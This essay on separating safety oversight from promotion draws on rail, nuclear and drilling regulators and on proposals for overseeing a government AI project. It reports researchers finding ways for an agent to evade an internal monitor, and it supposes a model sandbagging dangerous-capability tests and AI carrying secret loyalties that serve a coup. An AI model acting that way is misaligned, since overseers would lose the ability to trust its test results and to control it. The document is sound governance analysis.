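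Are the railways really safer? In the ten years before the reform, two collisions killed 40 or more people, and in the nearly 14 years since, none has. If the yearly risk had stayed the same, the chance that both collisions would fall in the first ten of these 23.7 years is

(10/23.7)² ≈ 0.18.

That could easily be luck. But traffic has more than doubled, and if risk rises with the number of passengers, the chance drops below 10 percent. The railways have probably become safer, though two accidents are limited evidence.

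### Whether the split deserves the credit

Several other things changed between 2011 and 2013, and most of them came before the split.

On August 10, 2011, the State Council decided to lower train speeds, and the fastest trains slowed from 217 to 186 miles an hour. Xiao notes that the ministry had already begun slowing trains on some routes before the crash. Lower speeds are a poor explanation for the later safety record, although they do give drivers and equipment more time to respond. D301 was traveling at only about 62 miles an hour when it hit the other train, and some trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 217 miles an hour in 2017 without another disaster.

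Better equipment is a more plausible explanation. Once engineers knew that the LKD2-T1 could show green when it failed, they could correct the fault without a new regulator. The ministry also recalled 54 bullet trains to test their sensors, ordered a two-month safety check and halted construction of new lines. It still regulated itself at the time, though the State Council was watching closely.

The corruption cases probably also helped. They removed the officials who had pushed hardest for speed, including Liu, who received a suspended death sentence in July 2013. For some contracts, officials had cut the bidding period from five days to 13 hours, which left little time to compare quality. But a tunnel contractor told Osnos in 2012 that "it's still the same rules," so bribery may not have declined much.

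The ministry's debts also slowed construction by making it harder to borrow for new lines. But the slowdown did not last, and the network grew from 91,000 kilometers in 2010 to 124,000 in 2016.

Because so much changed within two years, and there is no undivided Chinese railway for comparison, nobody can say how much the split contributed. I suspect it did little to prevent another collision like Wenzhou in the first few years, when the crash was still a recent memory. It may matter more now. Most of the managers from 2011 will eventually retire, and NASA's history suggests that their caution may go with them, but a separate regulator will still have to check new signals.

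### The Party above the regulator and the railway

Both the regulator and the operator answer to the Communist Party. The CCP Central Committee (2013) approved the reform plan ten days before the legislature received it. A later government reform plan (Xinhua, 2018) states that the Party leads everything, including the government. The Party chooses the heads of both organizations and can settle any dispute between them.

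This can be good for safety, because the Party can do things that an ordinary safety regulator could not. It arrested a powerful minister, and the State Council under its control investigated his ministry and cut the speed of the trains. The ministry had resisted reform for years, until the country's leaders decided to abolish it (Taipei Times, 2013).

But the leaders took most of these steps after a crash that humiliated them in public. Before it, they had wanted fast trains as much as the ministry did. If a separate regulator had existed in June 2011 and had asked for another year of tests on the Beijing–Shanghai line, it would have been asking the Party to give up the centerpiece of its anniversary, and the Party could have replaced the regulator's director. The Kunming investigation does not show whether the regulator could win such an argument, because no national leader had a stake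 in that maintenance job.

A safety regulator for a Chinese government AI project would face the same problem if China's leaders saw the project as a race with the United States. An American regulator might not be much safer from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but Congress could hold hearings on the firing and newspapers could report the reasons for it.

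## Studies that compare many agencies and operators

Historians write about reactor accidents, lost shuttles and train collisions, but rarely about a government plant that ran for forty years without incident. A collection of famous failures can therefore make almost any system of oversight look dangerous. Studies with larger samples also include the uneventful cases, so they are a better guide to whether public ownership or mixed duties usually go with worse results, though most of them measure ordinary pollution and minor faults rather than disasters.

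### Public and private polluters

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) starts from the conclusion of Wilson and Rachal's 1977 essay: "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." Wilson and Rachal thought that people who wanted more regulation might have to leave daily operations in private hands. They argued from examples, and most later research consisted of case studies, many about the Tennessee Valley Authority.

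In Konisky and Teodoro's own theory, a private water company can usually pass the price of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a city utility must first persuade politicians to find the money. Penalties are also weaker against governments because taxpayers end up paying the fines, as at the weapons plants, and no regulator is likely to close the only water supplier in town.

They tested this on two US laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, because both regulate public and private facilities that do much the same work. The air sample covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The water sample covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89 percent of them. The comparison adjusts for past violations,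 the state, local poverty and other differences.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | About 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | About 29% more | Yes |
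| Any punishment after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A financial penalty after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

The percentages, which also appear in a chart for policymakers (Teodoro and Konisky 2015), make the differences look larger than they are. A public power plant or hospital was only about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be a serious violator in a given year. A public water utility had about one extra health violation every 50 years. The testing failures are probably the most informative result, because a polluted river can cause health violations even at a well-run utility but doesn't explain why staff fail to take samples.

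When Konisky and Teodoro added every other large source of air pollution to their sample, the gap between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger sample. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that power plants and hospitals are unusual. They also argue that the insignificant gap in water enforcement still counts because their data cover nearly every utility. That argument is less convincing, since a small difference can arise by chance even in complete data.

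An earlier study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) found little difference between public and private water systems when other factors were held equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its analysis does show several differences, broadly consistent with those they found. The two teams disagree less about the numbers than about whether those differences matter. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

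Most of the public owners were local governments, and the federal government owned only 15 of the power plants. The theory's explanation for why governments break rules may not apply to a national AI project, which, unlike a town that can't afford new filters, would probably have plenty of money. Its explanation for why regulators go easy on governments applies better, because an official who hesitates to fine a city might hesitate even more to penalize a project the president cares about.

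### Nuclear plants with new owners

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's power reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the two groups of reactors:

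effect of a sale = (change at sold reactors) − (change at unsold reactors)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that applied to the whole industry, such as a new federal rule. She found that safety at the sold reactors had, if anything, improved. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more incidents.

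Her explanation is that an independent owner loses a lot of profitable sales during a shutdown, whereas a utility could recover many of its costs from customers. The Navy has a similar reason to keep its reactors in good condition, because it needs its ships to move.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of Hausman's analysis, using unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which became insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman, who had already called her estimates noisy, published a reply. The feared decline in safety did not appear in either analysis.

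The sellers were mostly private companies too, so this is not a test of state ownership. It does show that an owner's desire for profit need not make a plant less safe, at least under a strict regulator. In a summary of the research, Hausman says the effect she proposes relies heavily on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. Without one, an owner could keep selling electricity from a dangerous reactor until it broke.

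More recent studies have looked at the regulators themselves. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors with longer waits for their operating licenses later had fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. Reviewers may have used the extra time to find faults, though the plants could also have differed in ways the data don't capture.

Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, find that the NRC's less experienced inspectors tend to work at plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. They value this gain at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry, which is surprisingly large for a small change in scores. If the result holds up, a regulator's performance depends partly on where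 it sends its most experienced inspectors, and a law separating the regulator from promoters would not settle that.

### Agencies with one mission or several

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) argues that agencies can neglect goals that are hard to measure even without corruption, laziness or pressure from industry. An agency that shares all of Congress's goals may still neglect some of them if Congress can't see how well it is meeting them.

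Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and protect wildlife. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which hide. The agency concentrated on timber for decades, even after Congress passed laws in 1960 and 1976 that gave it broader goals. Biber acknowledges that Congress also kept asking for high timber sales, so the agency may have been doing what Congress wanted. He replies that the foresters' training and loyalties also pushed the agency toward timber, and that Congress has often tried to correct agencies of this kind.

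*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) compares regulators across the federal government, using performance scores that the White House budget office gave to federal programs under President George W. Bush. Regulators that also had other kinds of work scored lower on average than those that only regulated. This supports the case for separation, but the scores measured planning and management as well as results, and a good score did not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Agencies with several missions may also have harder jobs, since Congress doesn't assign duties at random.

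Carrigan nevertheless concludes that combining missions can be better than separating them. His main case is an agency that nearly everyone thought had failed because of its combined duties.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to split the agency because he thought its missions conflicted, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

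Carrigan argues that the combination does not explain the disaster, because the agency had already separated much of the work internally. Its revenue division operated mainly from an office near Denver, while a different division, with its own head, approved the well and oversaw drilling in the Gulf. He puts more weight on politics, since presidents and Congress had wanted more offshore oil for years. *Why Agencies Fail*, a political scientist's essay on the spill, similarly argues that the agency sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to.

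This is a good answer to the charge that collecting revenue corrupted the inspectors, but a weaker one to the charge that leasing did, because the same division handled both leasing and safety. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) describes an agency that approved drilling plans quickly. The agency accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the mammals of the Gulf and did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. Six years before the spill, a consultant had reported that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, and the agency required no changes.

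A separate safety bureau would have had less reason to hurry and might have caught the error about walruses, but it would have depended on the same politicians for its budget. Carrigan's case therefore suggests that reorganization can achieve only so much when elected leaders want production, as American leaders did during the arms race and China's did before the Wenzhou collision.

### When one agency can block another

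Biber prefers to keep some agencies without splitting them up and have another agency check them. The second agency might only comment, as the safety board for the nuclear weapons plants does, or it might have the power to block a decision. He thinks the power to block works best when private citizens can also sue to enforce the law.

Under the Endangered Species Act, the US Fish and Wildlife Service reviews other agencies' projects and usually asks for only minor changes. But in 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority from finishing the Tellico Dam, which had already cost more than $110 million, because it threatened a species of small fish. In the 1990s, lawsuits over the northern spotted owl forced the Forest Service to cut logging sharply in the Pacific Northwest.

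These cases count against Wilson and Rachal's view that courts can do little about disputes between agencies. So does one finding in Koppell's pilot study, that courts played an active part in four of eight public cases but only two of eight private ones. But Congress later exempted the Tellico Dam from the law, and the Authority completed it, which fits Wilson and Rachal's point about political allies. Citizens would also find it much harder to sue over a secret AI project, because they would first have to learn what it was doing.

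### The costs of separation

Lawsuits are expensive, and they are only one of the costs of giving a second agency power over the first.

A regulator may also lose expertise. Carrigan describes the debate over whether the Federal Reserve should supervise banks as well as set interest rates. Supporters argued that supervision gives the central bank information it needs for its other work. Opponents answered that several large banks had failed under its supervision. The same trade-off would arise if an AI safety agency had to leave the building where engineers train the models. Its staff would be less likely to adopt the engineers' assumptions, but they would also overhear fewer of the engineers' conversations.

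Separate agencies may duplicate each other's work or give conflicting orders. Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) treats coordination as an inevitable challenge when Congress gives several agencies parts of the same job. Biber gives the example of a forest with one agency for logging, another for mining and a third for recreation. Someone would have to settle their disputes, and would then face all the conflicting goals that the split was meant to remove.

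The complaint that the NRC is too cautious could apply to other regulators that have no responsibility for a technology's benefits. The Food and Drug Administration has to keep unsafe drugs off the market and get useful ones to patients promptly. Taking away the second duty would simplify its job, but some patients would wait longer for treatment.

Excessive caution can reduce safety. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argue that each new safety device in a reactor interacts with the rest of the plant and may create a new danger. At the Fermi reactor, for example, the metal that blocked the coolant was there to limit the damage from a meltdown. This is a reason to test safety measures as carefully as anything else, but a much weaker reason to put the promoter in charge of them.

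### From small violations to rare catastrophes

Researchers can compare thousands of water utilities because violations are common. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose meltdowns were twice as common under one kind of owner as under another, and each kind ran half of the reactors. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, a study would need roughly

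ln 2 = 2.8 × √(1/a + 1/b), with a = 2b,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of meltdowns under the two kinds of owner. The answer is about 49 and 24, or 73 meltdowns in all. With 100 reactors and one meltdown for every 2,000 reactor-years, this would take about 1,500 years.

Researchers therefore count smaller events and assume, as Hausman does openly, that these rise and fall with the risk of a large accident. The assumption is reasonable when small events and large accidents have the same causes, such as poor maintenance, but many of the worst accidents had other causes. Good maintenance would not have corrected the design of Chernobyl's control rods, and Rocky Flats won awards for preventing injuries while its waste drums leaked.

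Counts of small events can also mislead because the operators themselves often report them. In France, nuclear plant managers declare safety events to the authorities (Bizet, 2017), so a plant with more honest managers could look more dangerous. A state AI project that reported every strange result from its models might likewise look more dangerous than a more secretive project.

Owners also have different incentives to prevent small shutdowns and catastrophes. An owner loses money in every small shutdown and gets many chances to learn from them. Catastrophes are too rare to learn from in the same way, and Hausman notes that limits on liability already leave nuclear owners with too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. For an AI system that could do irreversible harm, even unlimited liability might come too late.

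Konisky and Teodoro's finding on financial penalties probably applies to state-owned AI better than their counts of violations do, because it concerns how regulators respond to violations they already know about. Researchers can observe that response without waiting for a disaster. But Konisky and Teodoro's evidence comes mostly from cities and towns, and no comparable sample exists for secret national programs.

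## Proposals for a government AI project and for its oversight

No country has put all its frontier AI development into one state program. The case for doing so therefore rests on predictions, and no one has implemented the plans for keeping such a program safe.

### Who wants state control

Some American supporters of a government project mainly want to beat China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably with the companies as its contractors. He welcomed this because he thought no startup could protect its models from Chinese spies. He also argued on safety grounds that a country two years ahead of its rivals, rather than two months, would have time to stop and fix a dangerous model.

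In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse).

Other supporters want to take AI away from the companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if investors give up on them. National laboratories would do the research, and public utilities would run the data centers. The laboratories would be open about their work, limit training runs according to their cost and public benefit, and abandon the goal of AGI.

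Giving up on AGI would probably do more for safety than the change of owner, but a later Congress could restore the goal. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress for oversight and propose no separate safety regulator. They would also set researchers' pay at civil service levels, which might drive away some of the people who best understand the risks. Neither company had collapsed by early December 2026, so the proposal's condition for a takeover had not been met.

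Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with. He attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would step in only when a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He treats this as permission to kill the first 50, which is unfair, because a company could still face lawsuits over smaller disasters. His better point is that the public can't see inside the laboratories, so it can't tell whether their warnings about extinction are honest or a sales pitch. But the public also sees very little of the nuclear weapons plants that the government owns.

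Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes state ownership in every form. He expects it to slow innovation and give politicians control over what AI models say. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might see slower innovation as a benefit. But one of his examples is relevant to safety. The Trump administration used the veto from its golden share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. A government that uses a veto to protect jobs might also use power over AI models for purposes unrelated to their dangers.

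In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI, rated the risks of four possible paths:

| Path | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
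| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These are the researchers' judgments, and they support the path the researchers already preferred. Still, the researchers expect a national project to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but not to make the models any easier to control.

### How well private developers check themselves

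A government project would replace a system in which companies mostly check themselves, with some help from outsiders they invite. The best known of these is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

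Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out a chain of claims about the company's models, for example that they were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research. Claude, the model family under assessment, reviewed the misalignment assessment, and the report included that review.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that the company had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

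In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

METR also reported in October on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested the system for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

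Outsiders can evidently find real problems, but the companies decide how much those outsiders see and publish. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the first October review but did neither. According to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), it then gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, and had no veto over their published analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

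Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

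Gyges is too dismissive of what METR can achieve, since METR publicly criticized Anthropic and helped expose a gap that OpenAI then closed. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, much like the NRC when the Navy asks it to review a reactor design. To improve on this, a government AI project would have to give someone outside the project more power than METR has.

### Ending one race and speeding up another

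Competition between companies is a problem for safety. Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Perhaps he wanted to slow down only if everyone else did. A single project would solve that problem inside the United States.

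A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how speeding up could in theory make the United States safer. By pooling the companies' computing power, a single project might gain a longer lead and use the extra time to work on safety before building anything too dangerous.

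Some made-up dates show how this could go wrong. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 42. If pooling brought the American date forward to 30 months, the project could spend twelve months on safety, instead of six, before China caught up. But if China responded with its own merger and brought its date forward to 36 months, the lead would be six months again, and both countries would have six months less to learn how to control AGI.

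Even if China didn't respond, the American government might not use its lead for safety. Forethought points out that it would be politically harder to pause a project founded to beat China. The strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends on leaders winning support by promising to race and then agreeing to slow down while they are ahead.

Forethought also doubts that a merger is necessary to calm the race between companies. Regulation could slow all of them. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. But regulation is difficult, as Forethought admits, and there is little reason in 2026 to assume that Congress will do it well.

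### One set of pause rules and one point of failure

A single project would need only one set of rules for pausing. With several developers, the least careful might cause a disaster whatever the others did. If there are *n* similar developers, each with an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If five developers each carry a 2 percent risk, their combined risk is about 9.6 percent. A single project replacing them could be four times as dangerous as any one company and still reduce the overall risk.

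However, this calculation overstates the advantage of a single project. Companies use similar methods and so may share the same flaws, in which case five developers are less than five times as dangerous as one. A single project with everyone's computing power might also build stronger models sooner. And it would have no competitors with the expertise and incentive to expose its mistakes.

The leaders of a single project might also use its AI to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) argues that people who plan a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help, but that advanced AI could do much of their work instead. Developers might train the AI to obey a few leaders, or give it secret loyalties that testers miss. The danger exists at private companies too, but with only one project, fewer independent experts could discover a hidden loyalty, and nobody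 else would have an equally capable AI with which to resist.

Forethought's best guess is that centralization would be harmful on balance because of this concentration of power, but it stresses its uncertainty. Its researchers put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others in the field do. Someone who puts that risk much higher could accept all their arguments about coups and still prefer a single project, provided it would be more careful.

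That condition is hard to guarantee. Forethought has not found a convincing answer to what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful.

### Better security and fewer outside testers

Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by RAND, a policy institute, that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign governments without state help. A rival that steals a model gains a reason to hurry, and a pause in the United States cannot stop the rival from using the stolen copy.

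A single project would have fewer security systems to defend but would attract more determined attacks. Forethought thinks the government could instead protect several private projects, or require them to meet a very high security standard. Security is therefore a good reason for the government to help private projects, but a much weaker reason for it to own one.

Secrecy would be the main drawback of a government project. Ackerman quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Someone leaving a classified project might go to prison for disclosing the evidence behind such a warning.

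In principle, the project could have both good security and outside testers, since giving six people security clearances would add little risk to a program that employed thousands. But the government would decide which testers got clearances and what they could publish. Anthropic's redactions show that companies hide evidence too, but METR was allowed to tell readers that important evidence was missing, and a government could classify that fact as well.

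### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project. Her design is meant to limit the damage if it does.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders on a regular schedule, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability, and each time effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that accounts for improvements in algorithms. At the time of the proposal, in 2025, OpenAI's policy used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. A smaller factor can trigger more reports. During a tenfold increase, a factor of two triggers three (at 2, 4 and 8 times the original level), while factors of four and six trigger only one each.

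Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block major steps, such as starting a large training run, using a new model inside the project, or giving a model access to more systems or data. Before each step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the step is safe enough. The people who want to proceed would therefore bear the burden of proof, which at NASA kept falling on the people with doubts.

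The design also separates internal audit from risk monitoring. An audit team would examine whether the project followed its safety rules and whether those rules worked. A risk monitoring team would only estimate the chance of catastrophe, and would have no say in whether to accept that risk. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the two because people who have to justify a decision may skew their estimates to support it.

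### A warning before a larger training run

Suppose the project is finishing one model and plans to train another with four times the computing power. A junior researcher notices that the current model does worse on dangerous-capability tests when it can tell that it is being tested. If it is hiding what it can do, the project can't rely on those tests to decide whether a larger model would be safe. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, events would go roughly like this:

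1. The researcher contacts a designated senior colleague, who halts the current run. Whoever holds this post does not interact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, the researcher sends a written justification to the audit and risk monitoring teams.
3. If they find the warning credible, it reaches the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.
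4. If managers dismiss the warning, the researcher can use a formal dissent process. A panel, ideally of experts from outside the researcher's chain of command, hears the case. A representative can speak for the researcher, who stays anonymous and can appeal.
5. The technical teams write a safety case for continuing, and the risk monitoring team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
6. The board votes. Resuming the halted run and starting the larger one both require a supermajority. If the board had five members and needed four votes, two doubters could block either run.

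The rising level of approval makes economic sense. A halt is worth its cost if

*p* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *H* is the harm that the halt would then prevent, and *c* is the cost of halting. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and lasts 100 days. An hour's halt costs about $420,000. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the halt is worthwhile even if the warning has only a 1 in 2,400 chance of being right. A week's halt costs $70 million, so the chance would need to be at least 7 percent. For an irreversible catastrophe, the harm is so large that almost any credible warning would justify the week.

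The board's decision would be harder than this suggests, because nobody can estimate these chances well. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that researchers may be able to train a very advanced model before they can write a sound safety case for it. If the board applied her standard strictly, it might have to refuse the larger run for months or years. She accepts that delay, but the president might not, having created the project to win a race.

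### How the halt could fail

The first weak point is at the bottom of the chain. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that managers may worry about staff sabotaging the project with false alarms, so she offers a weaker version in which junior staff can only request a pause. The safety teams must review the request quickly, and the run would continue in the meantime.

Legal protection for dissenters is also uncertain. According to the government office that handles whistleblower cases, nobody has tested whether existing law covers people who use dissent channels. Contractors have protection if they report a "substantial and specific danger," but a researcher who suspects that a model is hiding something may not be able to show that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure makes a catastrophe less likely.

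Secrecy could keep the warning from reaching anyone who isn't under pressure to deliver. The board would have the same access as the project's contractors, so it would be entitled to see more than METR sees at Anthropic. But DOE has withheld documents that the nuclear weapons safety board had a legal right to see. The AI board would need a way to punish a refusal, such as an automatic ban on the next training run until its members had seen the evidence.

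If intelligence officials report on the morning of the vote that China is three months from AGI, the result could change without anyone breaking a rule, and the report may be wrong. Several scientists from the wartime Manhattan Project later blamed its lack of caution partly on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the people who track rivals to work separately from the developers, who would gain from exaggerating the threat. She also wants the board to judge only whether a step is technically safe, though she concedes that fear of a rival could affect its judgment anyway.

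An override by the president is the hardest to prevent. In this design, the president can order a halt but has no stated power to restart a run. However, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably fire board members who voted against the president's wishes, and would nominate their replacements.

A president who wanted the larger run might only need to nominate distinguished scientists who sincerely thought it was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew these ideas tended to see more danger.

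The supermajority rule offers some protection if the board's members are fired. The AI project could not lawfully carry on without the board's approval, so the run would stay halted until the Senate confirmed new members. The nuclear weapons safety board, by contrast, loses influence when its seats are empty, because DOE can carry on without it. The approval requirement seems the most valuable feature of the design, and Congress could strengthen it by forbidding the project to spend money on any run the board had not approved.

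But the president could still order the run to start and call it a matter of national security. A court could decide whether that was lawful only if someone with the right to sue found out in time.

### A separate licensing agency

Congress could leave frontier AI in private hands and create an agency with the licensing power that Executive Order 14409 left out. The agency would regulate companies rather than another part of the government.

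Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, objects that such agencies end up serving the companies they regulate. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s and helped abolish it because it protected established airlines from competition. Kahn's warning was about commissions responsible for how well an industry performs. It applies more to a board overseeing a single national project, which might come to see the project's success as its own, than to an agency whose only job is safety.

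A licensing agency would also be subject to pressure from the president, who could probably fire its leaders. But if its leaders approved a reckless training run under that pressure, rival companies would have the knowledge and the motive to complain.

### Several projects under common limits

Forethought suggests two compromises. In one, several companies keep building frontier models, but each needs approval from a central body before it trains a significantly more capable one. Independent experts would still work at different companies, and every company would face the same limit. Engineers could also leave for a competitor if their warnings were ignored, which they couldn't do if the government ran the only project.

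Under the other plan, a central project does only the most dangerous work: the initial training and the safety tests. It must then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. Outsiders could study those models and find faults the project had missed. The plan does little about dangers that appear before the project shares a model, for example while its own staff are using it for research.

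Both plans also depend on how fast AI improves itself. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI sped up research 30 times, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, and she wants a hard limit on the speed-up. A central approval body could impose the same limit on every company, but it would need to measure how much faster each was working. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, and both the evaluators and the company's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

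### Inspectors who answer to Congress

Inspectors general already audit federal agencies and receive complaints from whistleblowers, and they can demand documents. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the AI project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to their agencies, but the president can remove them, as President Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

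GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term and can't be fired by the president. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. GAO could therefore investigate the project and warn Congress that the larger run was dangerous, but Congress could not authorize it to stop the run.

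GAO's advice might still be effective if Congress had to approve the project's funding every few months and refused to do so without a clean report. Legislators who feared losing to China might approve it anyway.

### International inspection

Foreign inspectors would not owe their jobs to an American president. They could also help ease the race between states, since each country might slow down if it could verify that the other had.

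But inspectors would have trouble knowing what to look for. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas a computation leaves no physical trace to show whether it was allowed. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends a separate project to build checks into the chips. One kind of chip would need a license to keep running, and another would not connect to a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. RAND thinks these checks are possible but might take several years to develop and deploy.

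This work could take place outside the secret AI project, perhaps at a DOE laboratory, and could include other countries. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent for rivals cooperating on verification when they jointly tested ways to measure each other's underground nuclear explosions while both were still building weapons.

A more ambitious option is to make the project international. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. In a related podcast, Forethought researchers discuss a US-led coalition modeled on Intelsat, the organization that countries founded to run communications satellites together. The coalition's members would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure and vote on how to run it.

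If the treaty let a minority of members block a training run, those members would have the power to stop the project and protection from dismissal by the president. Neither GAO nor an American board can fully have both. The United States would probably demand enough votes to prevent such a block. Even if it didn't, a president who lost a vote could withdraw from the treaty and, if the computers were on American soil, keep them.
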